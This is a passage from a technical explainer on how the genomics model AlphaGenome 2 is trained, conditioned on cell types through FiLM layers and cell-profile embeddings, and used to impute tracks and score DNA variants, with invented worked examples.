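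The mouse genome helps because mouse and human cells use largely the same transcription factors, but evolution has rearranged the sites where they bind. Memorising the sequence around a human gene therefore doesn't help the network with the mouse version. The mouse data are more limited, covering 47 transcription factors and 11 histone marks, compared with 772 and 30 for human.

### Condition refinement

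After pre-training, the developers froze most of each network and continued to train only the reference condition embeddings and the modulation layers, through which an embedding changes the network's calculations. This stage is called condition refinement.

During pre-training, the network has to learn both how to read DNA and how cells differ in reading it, and the large differences between genes dominate the error. The extra stage fixes the sequence-reading weights, so the network can reduce its error only by describing the conditions better or using those descriptions better. This is probably why the stage helps, and it should help most with similar conditions.

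Freezing also protects what the network has already learned. If all the weights could change, an update that improved the fit to one poorly measured cell type might worsen predictions for the others. But refinement cannot teach the frozen layers to detect patterns they missed earlier.

### Distillation

The developers used the eight refined models as "teachers" to train a single "student" model with the same architecture. They made random changes to DNA sequences, averaged the tracks that the eight teachers predicted for the changed sequences, and trained the student to reproduce the average. Gayoso and colleagues write that this transfers the teachers' robustness and their accuracy on variants to the student.

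A variant's effect is a small difference between two large and nearly equal predictions, so small errors matter a great deal. Suppose that a variant truly lowers a gene's expression by 6%, and that the eight teachers predict changes of −12, −3, −9, +2, −8, −5, −11 and −2%. The average is −6%. Anyone who had only the fourth model would have got the direction wrong. (These numbers are invented, and a real average would seldom land exactly on the truth.)

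How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance *σ*² and the errors of any two models have correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* models has an error variance of

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*].

The second term comes from each model's random start, and averaging eight models reduces it to an eighth. AlphaGenome 1 had 64 teachers, according to *Dark DNA Unveiled*. By this formula, going from eight to 64 would remove only about another 11% of the original second term, so using fewer teachers may not have reduced accuracy much. Adding models does not reduce the first term. All eight teachers had the same architecture and the same data, so averaging will not remove mistakes caused by either.

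The student is trained on mutated sequences because a student that learned to copy its teachers only on the reference genome might not match them on variants. Two networks can make almost identical predictions for the reference sequence and still respond differently when a letter changes. In pre-training, every network is trained only on the reference version of each place in the genome, because that is the version paired with measurements.

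If the student matches the teachers on both the original sequence *x* and the mutated sequence *x*′, it must also match them on the difference:

student(*x*′) − student(*x*) = teachers(*x*′) − teachers(*x*).

That difference is the predicted variant effect. No laboratory could measure thousands of tracks for millions of random sequences, but the teachers can produce predictions for any sequence. One input can also contain many mutations. For illustration, if 1% of letters changed at random, about 10% of ten-letter binding sites would have at least one change, so the student could learn from a single window how the teachers respond to many damaged sites.

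Training the student on the teachers' predictions for mutated sequences adds no new evidence about biology, and nobody has checked most of those predictions in a cell. If all eight teachers predict that a particular enhancer does nothing, the student will learn to predict that too.

The student scores variants faster than the group of teachers. It needs two passes per variant, one for each allele, while eight models need 16. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Cell Research*, likewise says that distillation in AlphaGenome 1 keeps the accuracy of a group of models with less computation. But a student that learns only the average loses information about how widely the teachers' predictions varied. In the example above, the spread from −12 to +2 would have been a useful warning.

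In the fourth stage, post-training, the developers kept the student frozen and connected it to a cell encoder, so users can describe a cell by its scRNA-seq profile instead of choosing it from the catalogue.

### What the data lack

AlphaGenome 2 was trained on two DNA sequences, the human assembly hg38 and the mouse assembly mm10, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*. Its training therefore included no examples of how people's genomes differ. The measurements came from donors and cell lines whose DNA doesn't exactly match these assemblies. A typical person differs from the human reference at 4 to 5 million positions, or around 1,500 in each million-letter window. Training ignores these differences and pairs each measurement with the reference sequence.

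A donor may have one copy of the reference allele and one copy of another allele. If the gene next to the reference allele makes 100 units of RNA and the gene on the other copy makes 60 (again invented numbers), the laboratory measures 160 units, or 80 per copy. The model is trained to predict that output from the reference allele alone, even though the gene next to that allele makes 100. Such mismatches are mostly small and occur in different places in different donors, so they act largely as noise. The larger loss is that the model cannot learn from the difference between the two alleles.

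A good argument for leaving personal genomes out is that, because of linkage disequilibrium, a model trained on them could learn to attribute a variant's effect to a harmless neighbour. But with training on only one reference genome, nothing in the first three stages corrects errors in the predicted size of a natural variant's effect.

Biohub's *Genomics research for all* presents VariantFormer, which instead learns from personal genomes to predict gene activity in each tissue. Its developers argue that a variant's effect can depend on the person's ancestry and on the other variants the person carries. AlphaGenome 2 can accept a sequence with several variants, but its training included no measurements showing how such combinations behave in people.

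DeepMind's documentation contains little information about the donors. For each single-cell track, the list gives the sample code and the source publication, but it has no column for the donors' ancestry, age or number. A user who wants these details has to look them up in dozens of original studies.

An unbalanced set of donors would do less direct harm here than in a GWAS, because the model does not learn from the donors' alleles, but it could still matter. People of African ancestry differ from the reference genome at more positions than other people do, so their measurements fit its sequence slightly less well. Cells also reflect the donors' lives, including their infections, diet and age, so a narrow group of donors would show less of what a cell type can do.

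Measurements of rare cell types have larger random errors because they are based on fewer molecules. A count of *N* molecules has a random error of about √*N*. In the example with four T cells, gene X yielded three molecules. At that rate, 4,000 cells would yield about 3,000 molecules, with a random error of about 2%. A cell type that makes up one in a thousand cells would contribute only 40 cells to a study of 40,000. Those 40 cells would yield about 30 molecules of X, with an error of about 18%, and the error would be larger for the many genes that are expressed far more weakly. The track list has no column for the number of cells either, so readers cannot use it to tell which cell types were measured well.

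The rarest cells may not have a track. If researchers did not recognise a small group of cells as distinct, they will have given it the label of a larger neighbouring group, and its data will have been included in that group's pseudobulk.

Even cell types with good RNA data usually lack most other measurements. Histone mark data cover 221 human samples, so at least 1,722 of the 1,943 samples with single-cell RNA have none. Data on transcription factor binding are even sparser. They include 772 human factors but average only about nine tracks per sample, and laboratories have concentrated on a few cell lines that are easy to grow. For most cell types in the body, AlphaGenome 2 has to use what it learned from other cells to infer where transcription factors bind.

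## How the network is told which cell to predict

AlphaGenome 2 takes three inputs: a stretch of DNA, a species and a condition. AlphaGenome 1 needed only the first two, because it predicted every track at once. Gayoso and colleagues explain that this was efficient but divided the network's capacity among all the tracks, which made it hard to capture small differences between related cells. AlphaGenome 2 uses the whole network for one condition at a time, and the condition affects the calculation from the earliest layers.

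### The three inputs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how macrophages regulate *ETS2*, the gene on chromosome 21 with an enhancer about 290,000 letters away. The researcher enters the million letters of DNA centred on the gene. AlphaGenome 2 also accepts three shorter lengths, but Google DeepMind recommends the full million for the best accuracy. The next longest, 524,288 letters, would reach only about 262,000 letters on either side of the gene and miss this enhancer.

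The researcher then picks macrophages from the catalogue of reference conditions. The model looks up that condition's embedding, a list of 256 numbers, in a table. It learned these numbers during training, without anyone deciding what they mean.

The species has an embedding too, and the model adds the two together, number by number:

*v* = condition embedding + species embedding.

If each embedding had three numbers instead of 256, adding an invented macrophage embedding of (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) to an invented human embedding of (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) would give *v* = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). Every human prediction uses the same species embedding, so that embedding can represent what distinguishes human cells in general from mouse cells.

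AlphaGenome 2 can distinguish two human conditions only by the 256 numbers it has for each. That is fewer than in AlphaGenome 1, where a single track at single-letter resolution had about 1,500 weights of its own. But those weights affected only the last step of the calculation, while the 256 numbers can alter it throughout.

The vector *v* also contains nothing about particular places in the genome, so the network has to infer which enhancers are active in a macrophage from the million letters the researcher enters. The map of open chromatin that EpiBERT uses is more informative, but it is harder to use for variants because it comes from cells with their own alleles and stays the same when the user changes a letter. AlphaGenome 2 predicts open chromatin instead of taking it as input, so the prediction can change with the sequence.

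### Feature-wise linear modulation

The network uses *v* through feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *FiLM* to answer questions about images. Counting the spheres in a picture requires different information from naming the colour of a cube, so they used the question to adjust the network that processed the picture. This halved the error of the best earlier methods on CLEVR, a standard test of visual reasoning. AlphaGenome 2 uses the condition to adjust the network that processes the DNA.

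FiLM does one multiplication and one addition:

output = scale × input + offset.

The input is one feature (usually called a channel) at one position. Each feature has its own scale and offset, which depend on the condition but are the same at every position along the sequence. A layer with 768 features therefore needs 768 scales and 768 offsets.

Each FiLM layer calculates its scales and offsets from *v*. Code published by Gayoso and colleagues shows the steps:

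*u* = GELU(*a* × *v* + *b*)

scale = tanh(*W*<sub>s</sub>*u* + *d*<sub>s</sub>)

offset = *W*<sub>o</sub>*u* + *d*<sub>o</sub>

In the first line, the layer multiplies each of the 256 numbers in *v* by a learned number from *a* and adds another from *b*. Different layers can therefore respond to different parts of the embedding. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Without it, the offset could only be a weighted sum of the numbers in *v*, and the scale could only be the tanh of such a sum.

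*W*<sub>s</sub> and *W*<sub>o</sub> are tables of learned weights that turn the 256 numbers in *u* into one scale and one offset per feature. For a layer with 768 features, the width of AlphaGenome 1's first stage, the two tables would hold about 393,000 weights (2 × 256 × 768). All conditions share these weights, so training on one immune cell's embedding can improve the network's predictions for another immune cell.

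The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A scale near 1 leaves the feature almost unchanged, and a scale near 0 removes it. A negative scale reverses the feature's sign, so evidence for activity in one cell can count as evidence against it in another. Because the scale never exceeds 1, FiLM cannot amplify a feature, but the weights in later layers can. This limit probably helps keep training stable.

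### A worked example

Take a feature that responds to the binding pattern of PU.1, the transcription factor that opens chromatin in macrophages. At one position, the DNA matches the pattern well and the feature has a value of 2.0. All the numbers here are invented. In a macrophage, the layer might use a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.3:

0.9 × 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.1.

In a T cell, which makes little PU.1, it might use a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0:

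0.1 × 2.0 + 0 = 0.2.

The DNA letters and the feature's value before FiLM are the same for both cells. After FiLM, the next layer receives a strong signal for the macrophage and hardly any for the T cell.

Now suppose that a variant damages the binding site, and the feature falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

| Invented numbers | Macrophage | T cell |
|---|---|---|
| Output, intact site | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Output, damaged site | 1.2 | 0.1 |
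| Fall caused by the variant | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The same damage has nine times as large an effect in the macrophage. The offset cancels out when one output is subtracted from the other, so at this step the effect depends only on the scale:

change in output = scale × change in input.

The offset can still matter in the next step, where neural networks usually apply a function that turns negative values into roughly zero. With a scale of 0.9 and an offset of −2.0, the outputs would be −0.2 for the intact site and −1.1 for the damaged one. Both would then become roughly zero, so the variant would have almost no effect on later steps. The offset can therefore set how strong a signal must be to have an effect in a given cell.

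A real feature rarely corresponds this neatly to one transcription factor. Networks tend to spread what they learn over many features, so changing the cell type would adjust hundreds of scales a little and a few of them a lot.

### Why all conditions start out the same

Before training, the weights in *W*<sub>s</sub> and *W*<sub>o</sub> are random numbers of around 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. Every entry in *d*<sub>s</sub> is 1 and every entry in *d*<sub>o</sub> is 0. The embedding therefore has almost no influence at first, and for every feature in every condition

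scale ≈ tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and offset ≈ 0.

Before training, the network shrinks all its features by the same 24% and treats a macrophage and a neuron identically. The shrinking loses no information because later layers can compensate for it. Differences between conditions appear only as training finds adjustments that reduce the error. This is a sensible starting point because most of what the network has to learn, such as what a promoter looks like, is the same in every cell. If the scales began at random values, the network would start with thousands of meaningless differences between cell types, which training would have to remove.

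Starting at 1 inside the tanh also lets training raise or lower the scales easily. The slope of tanh there is 1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42, so a small change in the weights changes the scale noticeably. Starting at 3 would give a scale of 0.995, which is closer to leaving the features unchanged, but the slope there is only about 0.01, so training would adjust the scale very slowly.

### From the first layers to the outputs

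AlphaGenome 2 has much the same overall design as AlphaGenome 1: an encoder that compresses the sequence, a transformer that connects distant positions, and a decoder that restores the detail. Every convolutional block of the encoder and decoder and every block of the transformer contains a FiLM layer. Each FiLM layer comes directly after a normalisation step, which brings the features to a standard size. Without this step, scaling by 0.9 could produce a strong signal in one place and a weak one in another.

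In the encoder, FiLM can strengthen or weaken short patterns of letters before the network combines them into larger units. This order matters, as the earlier example showed. Enhancer B worked mainly in activated T cells, and the network that merged it with enhancer A too early got the variants' effects wrong.

Suppose instead that the network applies the scales first. Each enhancer has a strength of 2, and the promoter contributes 5:

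resting = 5 + (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 2) = 6.2

activated = 5 + (0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 2) = 7.2

The sum in brackets is still a single merged number, but each state now has its own sum. If a variant disables B, predicted expression correctly falls by 0.2 in resting cells and by 1.2 in activated cells. The later layers can merge the enhancers without harm because the cell-specific adjustment has already happened. This works only if the early features differ between A and B, for instance because different transcription factors bind to them.

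FiLM also changes how much information one position in the transformer takes from another, because that amount depends on the features at both positions. For example, the position at the *ETS2* promoter could take a lot of information from the distant enhancer when the condition is a macrophage, and none when it is a neuron.

The decoder then produces a list of features for each letter, which the output heads convert into predictions. AlphaGenome 1's heads had separate weights for each tissue or cell line. In AlphaGenome 2, each head has a fixed set of output channels that all conditions share. Google DeepMind defines a track as one channel in one condition. The head for histone marks has 43 channels covering 32 marks, and the head for transcription factor binding has 911 covering 778 factors. Some marks and factors have a separate channel for each version of the laboratory method. The H3K27ac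 channel is the same for liver and T cells, so any difference between the two predicted tracks must come from the features the head receives.

Sharing the channels lets the network learn once how to turn features into an H3K27ac signal, using data from every condition in which that mark has been measured. It also lets the network predict an H3K27ac track for a cell in which nobody has measured the mark.

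With a reference condition, the user can request up to 13 types of output. They take several forms:

| Output for the chosen condition | What one number describes |
|---|---|
| RNA coverage, start points of RNA copying, open chromatin | The signal at one letter |
| DNA methylation | The share of DNA copies with the methyl tag at one letter |
| Histone marks, transcription factor binding | The signal in a bin of 128 letters, relative to a control |
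| Single-cell gene expression | One gene's counts per million |
| Splice sites | The probability that a letter is a splice site, and how often cells use it |
| Splice junctions | How often cells join two particular sites |
| Contact maps | How often two segments of 2,048 letters touch, relative to what their distance would suggest |

AlphaGenome 2 uses the condition to predict how likely each DNA letter is to be a splice site in that condition. AlphaGenome 1 predicted this probability only once for the whole body, in four tracks, although it did predict how often each tissue used a site.

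### Which layers need the condition

Gayoso and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a model to find out how much each contributes, to test where to add the condition. Most of the improvement over an unconditioned multitask model, which has parallel outputs like AlphaGenome 1's, came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder. Adding the condition near the end of the network, only to the output heads or only to the decoder, would have been simpler, but the resulting model was hardly better than the multitask one.

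This suggests that cell identity matters while the network reads regulatory DNA and combines its parts, and that adjusting the output afterward is too late. That fits the biology, since much of the difference between cell types begins with their transcription factors.

The result for the decoder may be poor because much of what distinguishes cell types is how they combine distant pieces of DNA, which a decoder can't easily redo. It receives the long-distance connections only after the transformer has made them, in the same way for every cell. A shortage of adjustable layers is unlikely to explain the result, because the decoder has many layers. In a U-Net, the decoder also receives detailed local features directly from the encoder, and FiLM could adjust these for each cell.

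Some of the gain may come from extra capacity rather than from conditioning early, because conditioning throughout the network lets nearly every layer specialise in the one cell at hand. An ablation shows what helps a particular network with particular training data, and is weaker evidence about how cells work.

Scooby's last-layer conditioning also added little accuracy, which is consistent with the result. But EpiBERT took in information about the cell at the very start and was still not much better than Enformer, so early conditioning may not explain all of AlphaGenome 2's improvement. This comparison is loose, because EpiBERT's input, network and training data were all different. Gayoso and colleagues attribute AlphaGenome 2's sharper distinctions between cell types to both early conditioning and the larger training set.

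### Other changes to the network

The developers also replaced AlphaGenome 1's batch normalisation, which standardises features using statistics gathered over many training examples. In a conditional model, those examples come from different cell types, and FiLM gives their features different typical sizes, so one set of statistics may suit none of them well. AlphaGenome 2 uses RMS normalisation and layer normalisation, which rely only on the example being processed. RMS normalisation divides each feature by the root mean square of all *n* features at that position:

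*x*<sub>i</sub> ÷ √[(*x*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *x*<sub>n</sub>²)/*n*].

Layer normalisation subtracts the average first. The mixture of cell types is probably one reason for the move away from batch normalisation, though many recent networks have dropped it for other reasons.

A smaller change affects the side branch used for contact maps. To build its grid of pairs, the network compares the features of two segments and must account for the distance between them. AlphaGenome 1 learned a separate encoding of relative position for this step. AlphaGenome 2 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which treats the features as pairs of coordinates and rotates each coordinate pair by an angle proportional to the segment's position. For segments at positions *m* and *n*, the angles are *mθ* and *nθ*. Position affects the comparison only through the difference between these angles, (*m* − *n*)*θ*, so the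 network can account for distance without a learned encoding.

### The price of one condition per pass

Predicting one condition per pass requires no extra passes when a researcher already knows the relevant cell. Scoring a variant in macrophages takes two passes, as it did with AlphaGenome 1. Comparing many cells does require extra passes.

In an example from Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome 1 scored one variant on chromosome 22 for 37 genes on all 667 RNA sequencing tracks, which gave 24,679 scores from a single request. AlphaGenome 2 would need 612 passes instead of two to cover the 306 human samples for which it has bulk RNA data, and 3,886 passes to cover all 1,943 samples with single-cell RNA data.

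Suppose that a variant takes one second per condition on one chip. Scoring it in all 1,943 samples would take 32 minutes, and scoring 1,000 variants, a modest number for a GWAS follow-up, would take more than three weeks. The software's batch methods accept a list of conditions, which makes comparisons more convenient, but the network still has to run for each one. A shorter input would reduce the computation but might cut off distant enhancers.

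A model that used the condition only in its output heads could avoid most of this computation by processing the DNA once, storing the result and repeating only the last step for each cell type. AlphaGenome 2 can't do this because the condition has already changed the features in the encoder. Most of the improvement from conditioning came from the layers where sharing results between cell types would save the most computation.

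Google DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses but still suggests AlphaGenome 1 for scoring a variant across all tissues and cell types at once, without choosing a condition. A researcher could use AlphaGenome 1 to shortlist variants and tissues, then run AlphaGenome 2 on the shortlist. This would save a lot of computation, but it could discard the variants for which AlphaGenome 2 is most useful, those that act only in a cell type that AlphaGenome 1 does not cover or does not distinguish from others. If there is already some evidence about the cell type, such as a concentration of a disease's risk variants in macrophage enhancers, it is safer to use AlphaGenome 2 to score every candidate variant in each of several related conditions.

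## Predicting for cell states and measurements absent from the training data

AlphaGenome 2 can make predictions for cells missing from its catalogue, such as a T cell a week after a vaccination or a macrophage from an inflamed joint. It can also predict the results of assays that laboratories have not run on a catalogued cell, and they have usually run only a few of the assays it can predict. It does both through the condition embedding, the 256 numbers that represent the cell. The model can calculate an embedding from the RNA of new cells, and it can combine any embedding with any kind of output.

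### Turning a cell's RNA into a condition

An scRNA-seq profile lists RNA counts for around 20,000 genes, and most of the counts are zero. The cell encoder compresses this profile into a short list of numbers that the sequence model can use. It is the first half of an autoencoder, a network whose second half reconstructs the profile from those numbers. Training reduces the difference between the original profile and the reconstruction. Training this way needs no cell-type labels, which made it practical for Google DeepMind to use more than 100 million human profiles.

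To compress a profile well, an autoencoder has to use the fact that the expression of many genes rises and falls together. Suppose, for illustration, that activated T cells express five genes together and the experiment detects an average of one molecule of each per cell. The chance of missing a given gene is about 37%, but the chance of missing all five is 0.7%. One number for the whole group is therefore much more reliable than the count for any single gene.

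The sequence model can't use the autoencoder's numbers directly, because the two networks learned separately and their numbers have different meanings. Gayoso and colleagues connect them with a two-layer adapter, a small network that translates one list into the other. In its usual form, such an adapter calculates

*h* = *f*(*A*<sub>1</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>1</sub>)

condition embedding = *A*<sub>2</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>2</sub>

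Here *z* is the autoencoder's list, the *A*s and *b*s are learned weights, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. Without *f*, the two layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The result replaces a reference condition's embedding. The model adds the species embedding and passes the total to the FiLM layers as usual.

The developers trained the adapter, which turns a cell's profile into an embedding, in the fourth stage, post-training, with the sequence model frozen. Such an adapter is usually trained on the error in the frozen model's predictions. For example, if the adapter gives an activated T cell an embedding for which the model predicts a resting T cell's expression, the mismatch with the measured RNA is used to update the adapter.

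Because the sequence model stays frozen, its predictions for the reference conditions don't change, and its predictions for the new cells can use everything it has learned about DNA. But no embedding can make up for DNA patterns that the model never learned to detect.

### Reference condition or own cells

To use this feature, a researcher picks human cells that appear to be in the same state and submits their scRNA-seq profiles, up to 256 cells per call, together with the DNA. The model then makes predictions for that state without any change to its weights. The traditional alternative, fine-tuning, requires the weights, which Google DeepMind plans to release only after the paper is formally published, according to Gayoso and colleagues.

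Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, says the most exciting part of the model is that it can predict how variants act in newly measured cell states, even from a small number of cells (文婷, 2026, *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*). This matters because rare states are the most likely to be missing from a catalogue.

More cells still help because they reduce random error. If a gene yields 0.1 molecules per cell on average, 256 cells yield about 26 molecules, with a random error of about 20%. Twenty cells yield about two, with an error of about 70%. The embedding should vary less than a single gene's count because it uses many genes at once. A researcher with several thousand cells can check its stability by submitting separate random samples of 256. If a variant's predicted effect changes a lot between samples, the cells do not define the condition well enough.

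Google DeepMind advises users to start with a reference condition, which covers most uses. A reference embedding is based on pooled data for that tissue or cell type, often from thousands of cells, and on chromatin or methylation data where laboratories have measured them, while an embedding inferred from a user's cells is based only on their RNA. Two laboratories that choose the same reference condition also get the same embedding, which makes their results easier to compare. Users studying mouse cells can only use a reference condition because the encoder accepts only human data.

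Using one's own cells is most justified when studying a particular state, such as cells after a drug treatment or infection, or a subtype that the catalogue includes in a broader one. Running the closest reference condition as well shows whether the extra data change the prediction. If a variant's predicted effect differs between "macrophage" and a patient's inflamed macrophages, the researcher has a specific prediction about the inflamed state, though the difference could also come from how the laboratory handled the cells.

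### The vaccine study

Google DeepMind tested the encoder on cells from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine, which were not in the model's training data. *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (Лищук, 2026) reports that the model distinguished T cells activated by the vaccine from resting ones, and predicted that a variant associated with severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells.

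The first result is the less impressive one, because activated T cells express many genes that resting ones do not, and standard software can separate the two from their RNA alone. But that software can't predict how a change in the DNA would affect each group. A geneticist who had used only one T-cell condition might have underestimated this variant's effect.

The dataset was new to the model, but the cell state probably wasn't. T cells respond to infections as well as vaccines, so a pool of 107 million human cells very likely contains many activated T cells. The test is therefore better evidence that the encoder works on another laboratory's data than that it works on an unfamiliar state.

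The prediction about the variant still needs confirmation. Researchers could test it with an eQTL study of T cells before and after activation, or by editing the variant into T cells and then activating half of them.

Which cell state shows the larger effect can also depend on whether the change is measured in absolute or relative terms. If a variant lowers a gene's expression from 10 to 8 in resting cells and from 100 to 80 in activated ones (invented numbers), the absolute fall is ten times larger in the activated cells, but the relative fall is 20% in both. The larger absolute fall mostly reflects the gene's higher activity in those cells. Only a difference in the relative fall would suggest that the variant acts differently in the two states.

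### Comparison with models trained on the same cells

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2, using conditions inferred from scRNA-seq, outperformed specialised models trained directly on the same cohorts. Those models should have had an advantage, since training had already fitted them to the cohorts' cell types and laboratory methods. Scooby's results on OneK1K suggest that training on a cohort helps.

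This is probably because predicting a variant's effect depends at least as much on how well a model interprets DNA sequence as on how exactly it represents the cell. A single-cell cohort usually covers one tissue and seldom includes data on histone marks or transcription factor binding. AlphaGenome 2's sequence model learned from single-cell studies across the body and from bulk data on both.

This also limits what the comparison can show about the cell encoder, because a strong sequence model with a roughly correct condition could outperform a weaker one with a perfect condition. Running AlphaGenome 2 once with the inferred condition and once with the nearest reference condition would isolate the encoder's contribution.

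The encoder is better tested on something that was not in the input, such as the effects of variants. Predicting the new cells' gene expression would be a poor test, because the user supplied it. The 256 numbers can't hold a separate value for each of 20,000 genes, but they can still represent which groups of genes are active.

A failure to predict expression can show that the embedding has missed a cell state. For example, if a user submits activated T cells and the model predicts low expression for the genes that define activation, there is little point in using the model to predict a variant's effects in that state.

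### When the cells give a misleading condition

Mixed populations are probably the easiest case to get wrong. As an invented example, suppose the network represents activation by a single number, from 0 for resting cells to 1 for activated ones, and a variant's predicted effect is zero up to 0.5, then rises steadily to 20% at 1.

| Cells submitted | Activation number | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
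| All resting | 0 | 0% |
| All activated | 1 | 20% |
| Half of each, averaged by the encoder | 0.5 | 0% |

The average of the true effects is 10%, but the model predicts no effect for the mixture. Neural networks contain many thresholds like this one, so an embedding halfway between two states does not necessarily give an effect halfway between theirs. A bulk measurement would have shown a diluted effect. Separating the groups and submitting each on its own is safer.

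Poor-quality cells cause a similar problem. Dying cells leak RNA, and sometimes two cells share a barcode and look like a single cell expressing a strange combination of genes. The enzymes that laboratories use to break up solid tissue can also switch on stress genes within minutes, so the encoder may represent a stressed cell when the researcher wanted a healthy one.

Differences between batches are harder to notice. If a laboratory processed its vaccinated samples with one kit and its unvaccinated samples with another, the two embeddings will reflect the kits as well as the vaccine. Cells that the vaccine should not affect can serve as a control. If predictions for the same variant differ between resting T cells from the two batches, a similar difference between activated and resting cells is weak evidence that activation changes the variant's effect.

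Google DeepMind warns that the model may fail to capture variation in data that differ substantially from its training data. Such a failure would be easy to miss because the model always returns a complete set of plausible predictions. For example, it might predict an ordinary T cell's measurements for an unusual T cell. Cancer cells are likely to be a problem because many tumours have extra copies of whole chromosomes. These copies raise the RNA from hundreds of genes without changing how the cell regulates them, and the encoder could wrongly encode the increase as a different regulatory state.

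Some cell states are barely detectable in RNA. The transcription factor NF-κB stays outside the nucleus until an inflammatory signal arrives, then enters within minutes and binds DNA. The RNA that codes for NF-κB changes little at first, so an encoder that takes only RNA as input can't detect the switch until NF-κB's target genes respond. Cells can also keep an enhancer open after an infection has passed, which can prepare them for the next one, while the nearby gene is silent. A cell with the enhancer open and one with it closed could have nearly identical RNA but respond differently to a variant in that enhancer.

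### Filling in missing measurements

Gayoso and colleagues gave all conditions the same output heads, so a user can predict the histone mark H3K27ac in a cell type for which the training data contain only RNA. Predicting a measurement that was never made for a condition is called imputation. AlphaGenome 1 could not do this because it had outputs only for combinations of assay and sample that laboratories had measured.

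A small grid shows why this can work. It gives invented signals for one enhancer and the gene it controls.

| Condition | RNA from the gene | Open chromatin | H3K27ac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monocyte | 80 | 8 | 32 |
| B cell | 20 | 2 | not measured |
| Rare macrophage | 60 | not measured | not measured |

Suppose that the network represents the enhancer's activity in each condition by a number *a*, and has learned from the measured entries that

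RNA = 100*a*, open chromatin = 10*a*, H3K27ac = 40*a*.

The macrophage's RNA implies that *a* = 0.6, so the model predicts the macrophage's missing values as 6 for open chromatin and 24 for H3K27ac. For the B cell, *a* = 0.2, so the model predicts 8 for the missing H3K27ac value.

During training, RNA from across the whole genome shaped the macrophage's embedding. The real model combines that embedding with the DNA around the enhancer, rather than looking up the RNA from the neighbouring gene. It calculates an imputed track the same way as any other. The only difference is that the model had no measurements of that kind in that condition to train on.

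The two extensions also work together. A researcher who has only scRNA-seq from new cells can use the model to predict their chromatin accessibility, as Лищук notes. But the model then has to infer the cells' condition from their RNA and predict the result of an assay that nobody has run on them, and either step could go wrong.

### How far to trust an imputed track

Google DeepMind attaches one of three labels to every predicted track:

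| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| observed | Laboratories measured this assay in this condition, and the model trained on the result |
| imputed_supported | Not measured, but the model can impute it from another kind of measurement in the same condition |
| imputed_exploratory | Not benchmarked, and to be treated as a hypothesis |

The labels describe the kind of evidence behind a track. They don't indicate whether the track is right about a particular enhancer, since an observed track can be wrong in places and an exploratory one can be right.

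The standard way to test imputation is to hide some real measurements during training and compare the model's predictions with them afterwards. The choice of score matters a great deal, since most promoters and many enhancers look much the same in every cell. Here is an invented example with four places in the genome:

| Place | Average over other cell types | Hidden measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
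| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

A model that copied the average would have a correlation of 0.99 with the hidden measurement, but it would miss the only place where this cell type is different, which is the place a geneticist would care about. Subtracting the average from both columns exposes the failure, because the copied predictions become zero everywhere while the measurement still has a difference of 15 at the fourth place. Scooby's developers removed averages in a similar way, and an imputed track should be evaluated the same way.

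The difficulty of the test also depends on which related cell types remain in the training data. Predicting H3K27ac in one kind of memory T cell is easy if the training data include H3K27ac from a nearly identical kind. To estimate accuracy for a rare macrophage with no close relatives in the data, a fairer test would hide each test cell type's close relatives too.

Even a track that passes may give poor estimates of a variant's effect. In the earlier example of resting and activated T cells, the network with the merged enhancer feature matched the measured expression perfectly but still predicted the variants' effects incorrectly.

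Imputation is riskiest for assays that laboratories have run in few conditions. In the grid above, the factor of 40 for H3K27ac came from monocytes alone. If the factor were 20 in other cells, both imputed values would be double the correct ones.

The real data are about as sparse for many transcription factors. AlphaGenome 2's human training data include only about two binding tracks per factor. Covering every factor in every sample with single-cell RNA data would take 1.5 million tracks, and laboratories have produced about 0.1% of them. Histone marks are better covered, with an average of 39 human tracks per mark, although a few popular marks account for many of these.

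If laboratories have measured a transcription factor only in liver cells, the model has no direct evidence of how the factor's binding varies between cell types. It could learn that the factor binds wherever its recognition sequence lies in open chromatin, and then predict binding in a T cell that doesn't make the factor. A user can catch this error by checking whether RNA data from the T cell show expression of the factor's gene. If they don't, the predicted binding is almost certainly wrong.

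Most scRNA-seq data contain little information about splicing. For variants that may affect splicing, Google DeepMind recommends using conditions with observed splicing data or full-length RNA sequencing.

Imputed tracks can also make a prediction look better supported than it is. Suppose a variant in an enhancer lowers the predicted RNA, open chromatin and H3K27ac in a cell type for which only RNA data exist. All three predictions come from the same network and the same 256 numbers, so they aren't independent evidence. If the network is wrong about the enhancer, all three will probably be wrong.

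A more modest use is to help researchers choose their next experiments, as 凤凰网 reports. A group with RNA from inflamed macrophages could impute their open chromatin around 20 candidate variants, then run ATAC-seq on the same kind of cells. If the regions predicted to open during inflammation are closed, the group learns, before starting months of gene editing, not to rely on the model for that state.

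## Scoring a variant and tracing it to a gene, a cell type and a disease

To score a variant, AlphaGenome 2 makes one prediction with each allele for the same condition, and the software reduces the difference between them to a number. A geneticist following up a disease association usually does this for every candidate variant in several cell types to find out which variant changes which gene, in which cells and in which direction.

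### Choosing the variants, the window and the conditions

Published GWAS results often list only the variant with the strongest association in each region. Any of its neighbours could be the cause, so starting from the whole credible set is better. For each candidate, Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* takes an identifier, a chromosome, a position, the reference allele (REF) and the alternative allele (ALT).

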